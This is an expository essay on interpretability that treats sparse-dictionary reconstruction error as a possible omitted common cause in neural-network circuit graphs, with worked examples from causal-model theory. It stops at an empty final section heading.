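# Reconstruction Error as an Omitted Variable in Neural Network Circuit Graphs

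## What are sparse dictionaries, reconstruction errors and circuit graphs?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a neural network arrives at its outputs. For language models, researchers usually split the network's internal vectors into a modest number of readable pieces, called features, and then draw a graph of how the features affect one another and the model's next word. The features never account for the whole of each vector, and the network also computes with the remainder, called the reconstruction error. A causal graph, whether of a medical treatment or of schooling and income, can mislead when it omits a variable that affects several of those it shows. Reconstruction error may be such a variable in graphs of neural networks.

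### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then assigns a probability to every possible next token. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer and one token position. Attention layers carry information between token positions, using several parallel units called heads. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within one position. They consist of many neurons, each of which combines its inputs using its own weights and applies a simple nonlinear function.

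A transformer layer adds its output to the vector it received and does not overwrite it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one block of the network as two such additions:

x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

At any depth, the vector equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. In their terms, a layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

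### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, which makes them hard to use as units for explaining a model. The usual explanation is superposition, the subject of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). On this account, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts.

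*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested how much the texts that activate a unit have in common, for neurons and for learned features of the open model Gemma 3 4B. Neurons scored about as well as learned features on the texts that activated each unit most strongly, but the neurons' scores fell noticeably when the sample covered the whole range of activity. Neurons seem hard to interpret mostly because of their weaker responses.

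### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers have responded to superposition by learning a new set of units. A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions. Only a few are active at a time, and their weighted sum approximates an activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early work that applied the idea to language models.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary while learning to copy its input. An encoder turns the activation x into a list of feature activities, f = σ(Wx + c), where W is a matrix, c is a constant vector and σ is a nonlinear function that sets most entries to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Df + b, where the columns of the matrix D are the dictionary's directions and b is a constant offset. The list f is much longer than x. For example, *Sparse Feature Circuits*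 (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used 64 features for every dimension of the activation.

Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂, usually plus a penalty on the amount of activity in f. These two aims conflict because more active features would rebuild x more closely, but a list of thousands of them would explain little to a human reader. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this two-part loss. Other designs enforce sparsity directly. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps the k largest activities and sets the rest to zero.

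The reconstruction error is the true vector minus the dictionary's approximation, e = x − x̂, which gives the decomposition

x = Df + b + e.

This equation holds exactly on every input because e is defined as the part of x that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained on a small model, Pythia-70M, the errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in x. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies e itself. The term "dark matter" has since been used for several different quantities, so a figure for it means little unless the quantity is specified.

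A feature here is one dictionary element together with its activity on an input. Researchers name it by looking at the texts on which it is active. The name does not guarantee that the element is a true concept of the model, so *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a large open collection of autoencoders, uses the term "latents" instead. The error term has no comparable name. It is a full-length vector that differs from token to token, with no short list of active parts to inspect.

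### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes what a vector contains at one point in the network, but not how an MLP layer turns one vector into the next. To connect a feature before the MLP with one after it, a researcher has to trace the effect through very many neurons, and the connection changes with the input.

Dunefsky and colleagues therefore trained transcoders. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different target: it takes an MLP layer's input and predicts that layer's output. Its reconstruction error is e = MLP(x) − TC(x), where TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction. The decomposition keeps its form, with the layer's output on the left-hand side. What the change buys is a simple rule for the direct effect of one feature on a later one at the same token position:

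contribution = (activity of the earlier feature) × (its decoder direction · the later feature's encoder direction).

The dot marks the inner product of two vectors. The first vector depends on the text, while the second depends only on the weights, so a researcher can compute the second once for all texts.

In a cross-layer transcoder, the design that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, adopted, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer ℓ is then a sum over the features of every layer up to ℓ:

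ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) f(1) + D(2→ℓ) f(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) f(ℓ).

Each layer has its own error, y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ), where y(ℓ) is the true MLP output. The extra connections simplify the graphs, but training takes considerably more resources. Researchers still use the plain type too, for example in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

Discarding these errors changes the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of a small 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder and discarded the errors. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which makes it harder than average text, but the loss is still large.

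The error also depends on the dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, across 13 openly available transcoders, close to half of the active features in late layers matched a single neuron in both encoder and decoder direction. The remaining features varied more between training runs. Since e is what remains after subtracting the dictionary's reconstruction, a second dictionary for the same model will generally give a different e on the same text.

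### The fraction of variance unexplained

The common measure of the error's size is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It is the sum of the squared lengths of e over a set of activations, divided by the sum of the squared distances of those activations from their average. Engels and colleagues write it as 1 − R², as in regression. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average vector gives an FVU of 1.

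A two-dimensional case shows the arithmetic. Let the activation be x = (3, 4), and suppose that the average activation and the offset b are both zero. The dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and only one feature may be active. The best choice is the third direction with an activity of 4.8:

- Reconstruction: x̂ = 4.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.84, 2.88)
- Error: e = (3, 4) − (3.84, 2.88) = (−0.84, 1.12)
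- Squared length of e: 0.7056 + 1.2544 = 1.96
- Squared length of x: 9 + 16 = 25
- FVU: 1.96 / 25 = 0.0784, or about 8%

With two active features, the first two directions would have rebuilt x exactly, so the error here is due to sparsity. FVU compares squared lengths, so it is only 8% even though the error vector, with length 1.4, is 28% as long as the activation, with length 5.

FVU measures the size of the reconstruction error, which is a poor guide to how much the error affects the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement for the MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B by keeping only the most active neurons. Without further training, its FVU was above 1. After they trained a linear correction, the replacement still had a substantially higher FVU than transcoders did, but it changed the model's predictions less.

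### Circuit graphs

A circuit graph is a directed graph whose nodes are features or other parts of the network and whose edges represent the effects of one node on another. An attribution graph is a circuit graph for a single prompt whose edges split each feature's input into linear contributions from earlier nodes.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give a simple example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continues with "Austin". The graph contains the chain

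Dallas → Texas → say "Austin".

A second chain runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to the same end point. Each node in this diagram is a group of features that the researchers assembled and labelled by hand. They tested the graph by changing the features inside the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

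This is good evidence that the intermediate step is real on this prompt. It is weaker evidence about the method in general, because Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from cases where the method worked, and they found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their full graphs also contain error nodes, which represent the reconstruction error at each layer and position. Lindsey and colleagues say they cannot interpret these nodes.

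### Structural equations and the do-operator

The arrows in such a diagram make causal claims, and the theory of causal models gives those claims an exact meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains the basics with a gas grill. Suppose that the igniter is on and there is meat on the grill. Three variables remain, each on a scale from 0 to 3: the gas level, the flame, and how well done the meat is. Two structural equations connect them:

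flame = gas level

meat = flame

A structural equation states how the variable on the left depends on its immediate causes on the right. The graph has an arrow from each variable on the right to the variable on the left, which here gives gas level → flame → meat. This is a directed acyclic graph, meaning the arrows have directions and no path along them leads from a variable back to itself.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. The notation do(flame = 1) means that the constant 1 replaces the equation for the flame. For instance, someone might turn the gas off at the burner and light a little kerosene. On the graph, this deletes every arrow into "flame". Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, proves that replacing the equation and deleting the arrows leave the same dependencies, although the graph alone does not record the imposed value. If the gas level is 3, the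 meat would ordinarily be well done. Under do(flame = 1), it comes out rare, and the gas level is still 3.

Someone who sees a low flame (flame = 1) on an undisturbed grill can infer that the gas is low, but someone who set the flame by hand learns nothing about the gas from it. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) gives the example of a garden sprinkler, where seeing it on suggests a dry season but turning it on is no evidence about the season.

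The same notation works for language models. Marks and colleagues measure an internal node's effect by running a model on "The teacher" with that node set to the value it takes on "The teachers", then recording how much the model's preference between "is" and "are" changes.

### The error as a possible missing cause

No causal model includes every cause. The equations for the grill leave out the oxygen its flame needs, on the assumption that there is always enough of it. We can't make a similar assumption about reconstruction error, because it changes with every token.

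Its effect on later computation is easy to write down. Suppose that a later feature reads the activation x along an encoder direction w. Its input from x is

w · x = w · Df + w · b + w · e.

In the two-dimensional example, a later feature with w = (0, 1) receives an input of 4, of which 2.88 comes from the dictionary's feature and 1.12 from the error. The error makes up 8% of the variance but supplies 28% of this feature's input. A feature with w = (0.8, 0.6) would receive nothing from the error. The share depends on how the error's direction lines up with w.

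By the rule for drawing arrows, e is therefore a cause of any later feature whose input it changes, and it can change the inputs of many features at once. A graph of named features shows none of these arrows. Causal graph methods commonly assume causal sufficiency, meaning that every common cause of two or more variables in a set is also in the set. Researchers can compute e for any prompt, but they cannot say what it represents. It remains to be asked whether e is a missing cause in the sense that would make the graph wrong.

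## What is causal sufficiency, and what goes wrong without it?

Most causes that a graph leaves out do no harm. Causal sufficiency rules out only missing common causes of variables in the graph. *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, a standard book on inferring causes from data by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, allows even a common cause to be missing if it has the same value throughout the population under study.

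A common cause of two variables, as the term is used here, affects each of them by a route that does not pass through the other. In the chain gas level → flame → meat, the gas level affects the meat only through the flame, so it is not a common cause of the two. A graph of only the flame and the meat can therefore leave out the gas level without violating causal sufficiency.

Because the definition exempts constant causes, whether a set of variables is causally sufficient depends on the population. In an example from Spirtes and colleagues, density and electrical conductivity vary independently among copper pennies. In a mixture of lead and copper pennies the two are correlated, because the metal affects both. Density and conductivity are therefore a causally sufficient set for the copper pennies but not for the mixture.

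### Independent disturbances and the Markov condition

Judea Pearl, in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the first chapter of his book *Causality*, expresses the same requirement through structural equations. He writes the equation for each variable as

Xᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

where PAᵢ stands for the variable's parents, meaning its direct causes in the graph, and Uᵢ is a disturbance that collects the factors the model omits. In one of his examples, rain or a sprinkler can make a pavement wet, and the pavement's disturbance includes such things as a broken water pipe. Pearl calls an acyclic model Markovian if all its disturbances are independent of one another. An omitted common cause would enter two disturbances at once and normally make them dependent.

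Pearl derives this independence from two assumptions. The first, causal sufficiency, is that the model includes every variable that causes two or more of the others. The second is that there is no correlation without causation, meaning that if two variables are dependent, either one causes the other or a third variable causes both.

Independent disturbances lead to the causal Markov condition, which says that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything except its own effects. For example, once a child has caught chickenpox, her chance of a rash no longer depends on whether she caught it at daycare or at a playgroup. The condition follows because, when a variable's direct causes are held at given values, only its own disturbance can still make it vary. The variables it does not affect depend only on other disturbances, which are independent of its own. That independence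 fails if two disturbances share a hidden source, so Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, limits the condition to sets of variables without hidden common causes.

Much causal inference from data relies on causal sufficiency. If two variables stay correlated no matter which other variables a researcher holds constant, the researcher concludes that one directly causes the other and draws an arrow between them. That arrow may be false if causal sufficiency doesn't hold.

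### Three kinds of omitted variable

Pearl's pavement example has five variables in all:

season → sprinkler → wet pavement → slippery pavement

season → rain → wet pavement

The broken pipe is a cause of only one of these variables. Leaving out such a cause makes the affected variable look partly random but leaves the arrows correct. Spirtes and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit whose output wire carries current only if both input wires do. The first input is on half of the time and the second, independently, 40% of the time. Someone who cannot see the second input finds that the output is on 40% of the time when the first input is on, and never when it is off. The arrow from the first input to the output is correct, and so is the prediction that switching on the first input would turn on the output 40% of the time, as long as the second input behaves as before.

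An omitted mediator is a missing variable that lies on a path from a cause to its effect. If the graph leaves out "wet pavement", the arrows from the sprinkler and the rain run straight to "slippery pavement". Both arrows are still true, but the coarser graph can't predict what happens when someone intervenes on the missing variable, for instance by drying the pavement. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. Striking a match is a direct cause of its lighting until someone adds the temperature of the match head to the graph.

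A mediator can also be a common cause. Spirtes and colleagues discuss a supposed counterexample to the Markov condition, a television with an unreliable switch. Suppose that turning on the switch closes the circuit 80% of the time, and that a closed circuit always gives both sound and picture. With the switch on, the picture appears 80% of the time, but it appears every time there is sound, so the two are correlated even given the switch, their only cause in the graph. They reply that the graph omits the state of the circuit, which lies between the switch and each effect and is a common cause of both. The arrows from the switch remain true, but a method that assumes causal sufficiency would add a false arrow between sound and picture. A vector in the middle of a neural network could play the same role as the circuit, since it depends on earlier layers and feeds many later units.

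An omitted common cause can hide a real effect. In Pearl's equations, the sprinkler runs in spring and summer and it rains in autumn and winter, so without disturbances the pavement is wet all year. An observer who records only the sprinkler and the pavement finds no relation between them, even though turning off the sprinkler in July would leave the pavement dry.

Omitting a common cause can also make an effect appear where none exists. Spirtes and colleagues quote a case that the statistician Udny Yule published in 1903. Half of all fathers and half of all sons have some trait, only 10% of mothers and daughters have it, and the trait is not inherited. A researcher pools equal numbers of father–son and mother–daughter pairs without recording their sex. In the pooled records, 30% of all offspring have the trait, but 43⅓% of those whose parent has the trait also have it. The trait looks heritable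 only because the sex of the pair affects how likely both parent and offspring are to have it.

Remote common causes matter less. The tilt of the Earth's axis affects both the sprinkler and the rain, but only through the season, so a graph that includes the season can omit the tilt. Under the convention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, modellers therefore need to mark only the closest missing common causes, those that would be direct causes of two variables if added to the graph.

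### Omitted variable bias

In a linear model, a short calculation gives the size of the error. Suppose that Y depends on a measured cause X, an omitted cause U, and noise ε that is uncorrelated with X:

Y = bX + cU + ε.

The number b is the effect of X on Y with U held fixed. A regression of Y on X alone estimates the slope Cov(X, Y) / Var(X), where Var(X) is the variance of X and Cov(X, Y), the covariance, measures how far X and Y vary together. Substituting the equation for Y gives

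Cov(X, Y) = b Var(X) + c Cov(X, U),

because the noise contributes nothing. Dividing by Var(X) gives

slope = b + c · Cov(X, U) / Var(X).

The second term is the omitted variable bias. It equals the effect of U on Y multiplied by the slope from regressing U on X. The bias is zero if U does not affect Y (c = 0) or if U is uncorrelated with X. If many variables are omitted, each contributes such a term, and the terms may cancel. More data will not remove the bias, since the formula already describes a regression with unlimited data.

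For example, let X = U + V, where U and V are independent and each has variance 1, and let c = 2. Then Var(X) = 2 and Cov(X, U) = 1, so the bias is 2 × 1/2 = 1. The regression gives:

- a slope of 1 if X has no effect at all (b = 0)
- a slope of 0 if the true effect is −1
- a slope of +0.5 if the true effect is −0.5, which is the wrong sign

Sensitivity analysis uses such formulas in reverse, to find how strong U would have to be to overturn a result.

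The formula is the same whichever way the arrow between X and U points, but its meaning changes. If U causes X, the second term is confounding. If X causes U, so that U = aX + noise, the slope is b + ca, where b is the direct effect of X on Y and ca is the effect through U. The slope is then the total effect of X on Y, so omitting U does not bias an estimate of what changing X would do to Y.

With several regressors, the bias in each coefficient is c times the coefficient that variable would have in a regression of U on all the regressors. Adding a regressor can therefore create bias. In a simplified version of an example from Spirtes and colleagues, a chemist suspects that a substance A forms a product D directly, as well as through the accepted intermediate C. He cannot control C, so he uses statistics to compare trials with the same amount of C. More A still goes with more D, and he announces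 that there is a second reaction. There is no second reaction, and the association arises because an impurity F affects both C and D.

Illustrative equations show how this can happen. Let F be independent of A, and let

C = A − F

D = C + 2F.

Substituting for C gives D = A + F, so a regression of D on A alone has a slope of 1, the correct total effect. But F = A − C, so D also equals 2A − C. A regression on both A and C therefore estimates direct effects of 2 for A and −1 for C, when the true values are 0 and +1. The false arrow starts at A, even though the omitted variable neither causes A nor correlates with it. Omitting a common cause can therefore distort other edges in the graph as well as the edge between its two effects. Spirtes and colleagues advise against using multiple regression to identify causes from uncontrolled studies unless the researcher has very strong prior causal knowledge.

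### Latent projection

Researchers can also admit in the graph itself that common causes are missing, by drawing bidirected edges (↔). Latent projection converts a full graph into a smaller one that shows only the observed variables. Richardson, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs*, credit the operation to Thomas Verma and Pearl, who published it in 1990. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) gives the rules for removing one hidden variable u that lies between two observed variables:

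- w₁ → u → w₂ becomes w₁ → w₂
- w₁ ← u → w₂ becomes w₁ ↔ w₂
- w₁ ↔ u → w₂ becomes w₁ ↔ w₂

Modellers can remove several hidden variables one at a time, and *A matrix algebra for graphical statistical models* (2024) confirms that the order does not affect the result. Removing the circuit from the television example leaves switch → sound, switch → picture and sound ↔ picture. The two ordinary arrows represent the circuit's role as a mediator, and the bidirected edge represents its role as a common cause.

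The projected graph is simpler partly because it no longer records what the hidden variables were. Richardson and colleagues point out that infinitely many graphs with hidden variables can imply the same independences in the observed data, while there are only finitely many mixed graphs over the observed variables. The statistical model they attach to a mixed graph generally allows some data that the full graph would rule out. Pairwise edges also cannot distinguish one hidden cause of three variables from three hidden causes that each affect two of them. *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (2014) extends projection with edges that can join more than two variables.

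Circuit graphs put numbers on their edges, so the most serious problem for them is that some effects can't be calculated from observation. If a graph contains both X → Y and X ↔ Y, the regression slope is the sum of the true effect and the bias, and the two can't be separated using data on X and Y alone.

### The FCI algorithm

Projection starts from a graph that the researcher already has. The FCI (Fast Causal Inference) algorithm of Spirtes and colleagues is instead designed to learn a graph from data without assuming causal sufficiency. Algorithms in this family first connect every pair of variables, then delete an edge if its two variables become independent when some set of other measured variables is held constant. They use the pattern of deletions to work out edge directions. FCI adds further tests because hidden common causes can cause errors in the simpler versions.

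In FCI's output, A → B means that A causes B, possibly through other variables, and A ↔ B means that the two share a hidden cause. FCI puts a small circle at the end of an edge when the evidence does not determine the direction. For example, A o→ B means that either of these could be true, but that B does not cause A.

The result is correct given unlimited data if the Markov condition holds for the full graph, including hidden variables, and the data are faithful to that graph. Faithfulness means that every independence in the data follows from the graph rather than from an exact numerical coincidence. The regression example with b = −1 violates faithfulness because the bias exactly cancels the effect. X and Y are then uncorrelated, so the algorithm would wrongly delete the edge between them.

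Even when its assumptions hold, FCI may determine little about the causal structure. Richardson and colleagues give an example with four observed variables and one hidden common cause of X₂ and X₄. Every pair of observed variables stays dependent, whichever others the researcher holds constant. FCI therefore returns a graph with all six possible edges and no directions, although the true graph has no arrow from X₁ to X₄. The data contain evidence that this arrow is missing, but the evidence is a more complicated equation that FCI does not test.

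### What an intervention has to do

Experiments offer another way round a missing common cause. On the philosopher James Woodward's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out, X causes Y if some suitable intervention on X would change Y. An intervention I on X with respect to Y must meet four conditions:

1. I is the only cause of X, so X no longer depends on its usual causes.
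2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. I does not itself result from anything that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

The first condition breaks the link between X and its omitted causes, and the others stop the intervention from introducing a new link. In the regression formula, a confounder U then has no covariance with X, so the slope equals b even if the researcher hasn't measured U or doesn't know it exists.

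An experimenter can set a variable by hand and still violate these conditions. *Causation and Manipulability* considers an experimenter who sets a barometer's dial after looking up the air pressure. The dial will still predict the weather because the pressure affects both the experimenter's choice and the weather, which violates the third condition. A drug trial in which taking a pill has a placebo effect violates the second.

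Woodward's account also gives a test for direct causation. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if intervening on X changes Y while separate interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed. The chemist mistakenly relied on comparing cases in which the other variables had the same values, which does not meet this standard. When a second chemist adds an agent that stops C from producing D, the apparent direct effect of A disappears.

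*Causation and Manipulability* gives a pair of models that shows why observation cannot replace this test. In the first, X affects M and both affect Y:

M = aX + N

Y = bX + cM + V.

Here N and V are disturbances. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = (b + ac)X + W, where W = cN + V. A second model, with the same equation for M and this new equation for Y, fits the same correlations but has no arrow from M to Y. Its disturbances N and W are correlated, as they would be if M and Y had a hidden common cause. Only an intervention on M can distinguish the two models, because it changes Y in the first but not in the second.

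An intervention on X gives the total effect of X, including effects through hidden mediators, but does not reveal how many routes that effect takes. It also removes the evidence of a confounder. Spirtes and colleagues point out that experiments on A and C cannot distinguish between two cases. In the first, A causes C and the two also share a hidden cause. In the second, A affects C both directly and through a hidden mediator.

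It can also be hard to tell whether an intervention changed only its target. Spirtes and colleagues imagine a trial that randomly assigns people to smoke or abstain. Unknown to the experimenter, the smoke is harmless, but a chemical in the cigarette paper causes cancer. Randomisation prevents people's earlier habits and genes from influencing who smokes, but the assignment still affects cancer through the paper, so the experimenter wrongly concludes that the smoke causes cancer.

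## Can a fully recorded network have an omitted variable?

Epidemiologists and chemists usually omit a common cause because they cannot measure it or have not thought of it. Interpretability researchers seem better off, because the computer running a language model can save every number it computes. One could therefore object that a neural network has no hidden variables, so causal sufficiency holds automatically.

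### The objection and its premises

The objection starts from the fact that researchers with access to a model can record every activation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) contrasts neural networks with weather, brains and economies because researchers can measure and change a network's smallest variables with perfect precision.

The network is also deterministic, so the same weights and tokens always produce the same activations and output probabilities. The only random step is when a program draws the next token. In Pearl's notation, the equations inside the network have no disturbances U through which an omitted common cause could act.

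Researchers can compute the reconstruction error, e. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this for the open model Gemma 2 2B, with a sparse autoencoder after each of its 26 layers. It then adds e back to the reconstruction so that the model runs as before.

These premises are correct, and they imply that the researcher can observe everything in the network, but causal sufficiency depends on what the graph leaves out.

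### Sufficiency depends on the chosen variables

Suppose a hospital has recorded every patient's age, doctors treat older patients differently, and older patients recover more slowly. A graph of treatment and recovery that leaves out age is still missing a common cause of both. The records make it easy to add age to the graph, but age remains an omitted variable until someone does.

The *Hidden Variables* chapter of *Elements of Causal Inference*, by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, says that causal sufficiency should be understood relative to a larger set of variables. Hoffmann-Kolss (2024) argues in *Bread prices and sea levels* that this leads to a regress. We can trust what the larger set implies about common causes only if that set is causally sufficient, which we can judge only relative to a third set, and so on.

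In a neural network, the regress ends with the tokens and the full list of activations. We know the equations for this set, and nothing outside it affects the activations except through the tokens. Researchers can therefore judge any smaller set against the full one.

Researchers use much smaller sets. The dictionaries in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* contain 425,984 features in total. On each example, about 10,700 to 31,100 of them differ in activity between the original prompt and an altered version, and only these can receive a nonzero effect score. The chain from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" has three nodes.

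Adding the error at every layer and position would supply the missing information, because f and e together determine x. Marks and colleagues include error terms in their circuits for this reason, so the objection partly applies to their graphs. But an explanation that mentions only named features still omits the error, even if the graph includes error nodes.

### Randomness comes from the inputs

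A deterministic system can still produce correlations. Spirtes uses deterministic equations in which all the randomness comes from the starting values, which vary across a population. For a language model, the starting values are the tokens of the prompt, and the population is the text from which researchers draw their prompts. Two features correlate if the properties of text that activate them tend to occur together, so the same weights can produce different correlations on news articles and on computer code.

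Correlations and regression slopes are undefined for a single prompt because they require variation across prompts. The edges of an attribution graph come from the weights and the dictionary, not from such a regression. However, training the dictionary involves something close to a regression, which can introduce omitted-variable bias.

Determinism creates a separate problem for algorithms that learn graphs from data. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) considers the chain X → Y → Z, where X completely determines Y. Once X is known, Y carries no further information about Z, so Y and Z are independent given X. The chain also makes X and Z independent given Y. The PC algorithm, which is simpler than FCI but deletes edges by the same rule, would remove both edges to Z, leaving Z unconnected to its causes.

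*Factored space models* (2024) gives an example closer to neural networks, in which Y is the average of the entries of a vector X, and Z is Y plus noise. The same two independences appear, and the paper concludes that in general no graph can exactly represent the independences among variables linked by a deterministic function. A feature's activity is likewise a function of the activation x. Holding x constant also holds the feature constant, so comparing prompts with the same x can't show whether a later effect is due to the feature or to some other part of x. More complete records do not help. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) concludes that data can identify the role of a fully determined variable only if an intervention on it breaks its dependence on its parents.

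### A feature and its error do not cause each other

The feature activities f and the error e at one layer and position are both calculated from the same vector x. The equation e = x − Df − b defines e and does not describe a process by which either f or e could change the other.

Spirtes explains the general point with two particles whose positions, P₁ and P₂, are independent and have variance 1. Someone could describe the same particles using

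C = 2P₁ + P₂

D = P₁ + 2P₂.

C and D each have variance 5 and their covariance is 4, so their correlation is 0.8. Neither causes the other. C and D are only another way of describing the positions at the same moment, so the positions are not a hidden common cause. In the same way, f and e can correlate without an arrow between them.

A graph should not contain x, f and e as separate variables. Causal models commonly require that every combination of their variables' values be possible, and the definition of e rules out nearly all combinations of these three. Hoffmann-Kolss argues that causal sufficiency, taken literally, conflicts with this requirement. Her example is a storm and a barometer whose common causes include the air pressure at two times and the difference between them. Sufficiency requires including all three variables, although any two determine the third. For a network, the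 practical solution is to include either x alone or f together with e.

Even f and e can't vary entirely freely. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, x was (3, 4), a single feature had an activity of 4.8, and the error was (−0.84, 1.12). If a researcher sets that feature to zero and leaves the error in place, the activation becomes (−0.84, 1.12). The dictionary would encode this activation with a different feature, with direction (0, 1), at 1.12, so the combination of no active features and an error of (−0.84, 1.12) never occurs when the model runs normally. A researcher can still impose it by bypassing the encoder, but the later layers may then receive a vector unlike any they normally process.

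### A worked example

Let u, p and q be three independent properties of the input, each with variance 1. An activation has two directions, d₁ and d₂, at right angles and of length 1. The amounts along them are

f = u + p

m = u + q.

The dictionary contains d₁ but not d₂, so f is a captured feature and the reconstruction error is e = m d₂. A later feature reads the activation along 0.5d₁ + d₂, and its input is

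g = 0.5f + m.

Raising f by 1 while m stays the same raises g by 0.5, so the true effect is 0.5. Suppose a researcher regresses g on f across many prompts. The variance of f is 2, and the covariance of f and m is 1, because they share u. By the formula for omitted variable bias, the slope is 0.5 + 1 × 1/2 = 1.0, twice the true effect. The regression is wrong even though every quantity in the example is recorded and the equation for g contains no noise.

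The error is not itself a common cause of f and g, because it does not affect f. Their common cause is u, which affects g through the missed direction:

f ← u → m → g

Including m in the regression solves the problem. The coefficients are then exactly 0.5 for f and 1 for m, even though the graph still omits u, a common cause of f and m. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) describes the same structure in a model that refuses harmful requests. An activation may predict refusal very well only because another concept in earlier layers affects both.

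The size of the bias depends on the prompts, even when the weights stay the same. If u is the same in every prompt, f and m are uncorrelated and the slope is the correct 0.5. If the variance of u is 4, the slope is 0.5 + 4/5 = 1.3.

The missed direction can also make two later features look related. Let

g₁ = m + n₁

g₂ = m + n₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are independent noise with variance 1 and stand for whatever else the two features respond to. Each feature has variance 3 and their covariance is 2, so they correlate at 2/3, although neither affects the other. Holding f constant reduces the correlation only to 0.6. An algorithm that assumes causal sufficiency would connect g₁ and g₂ with an edge. Here m, and so the error, is a missing common cause in the strict sense.

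Hoffmann-Kolss proposes replacing causal sufficiency with monotonicity, which requires that adding more variables to a model would not remove any of its causal relations. The edge between g₁ and g₂ violates this condition because adding m to the graph removes it. The edge from f to g satisfies the condition, even though its estimated strength is twice the true value. Monotonicity is therefore too weak for circuit graphs, which assign a strength to each edge.

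### Bias inside the dictionary

The example assumes that the decoder writes f along d₁ alone, but training may not produce such a decoder. For a fixed encoder, choosing the decoder that minimises squared error amounts to regressing x on f. Because f partly predicts m, with a slope of 1/2, the best decoder direction is d₁ + 0.5d₂, and the remaining error is (m − 0.5f)d₂.

This error is uncorrelated with f, but a researcher who now calculates the feature's effect from the weights gets 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.0, the same as the biased slope, because the decoder includes part of the missed direction. Adding this decoder direction to the activation does raise g by 1.0, so the calculation is correct for the dictionary's feature. But it is wrong for the amount along d₁, which the researcher may believe the feature measures.

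The lack of correlation holds only on the training text. Circuit studies often use much narrower sets of prompts. If u is constant in such a set, the slope of g on f is 0.5, while the effect calculated from the weights is still 1.0.

### Directions that always coincide

Now let p and q have no variance, so that f and m both equal u on every prompt. The slope of g on f alone is 1.5. A regression on both f and m has no unique solution, since any two coefficients that add up to 1.5 fit the data perfectly. The true pair (0.5, 1) fits as well as (1.5, 0), which attributes the whole effect to the captured feature, or (0, 1.5), which attributes none of it to that feature. Recording more prompts of the same kind won't identify the true pair.

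Joshi and colleagues point out that a method cannot recover sentiment and topic separately if the two always change together in the data. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same and can't be told apart until someone brings a magnet near them.

A researcher could distinguish f from m by finding prompts on which they differ, or by changing f by hand while keeping m fixed. The weights also distinguish them, because the later feature's encoder has a component of 0.5 along d₁ and 1 along d₂. But the researcher would need to know that d₁ and d₂ are separate directions, and on these prompts the activation varies only along their sum. A dictionary trained only on these prompts could learn one feature for the sum, with no reconstruction error and an effect of 1.5.

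That single feature would adequately describe these prompts, but it would give wrong predictions for prompts where the two directions don't vary together and for interventions that change only one of them.

### What causal abstraction permits

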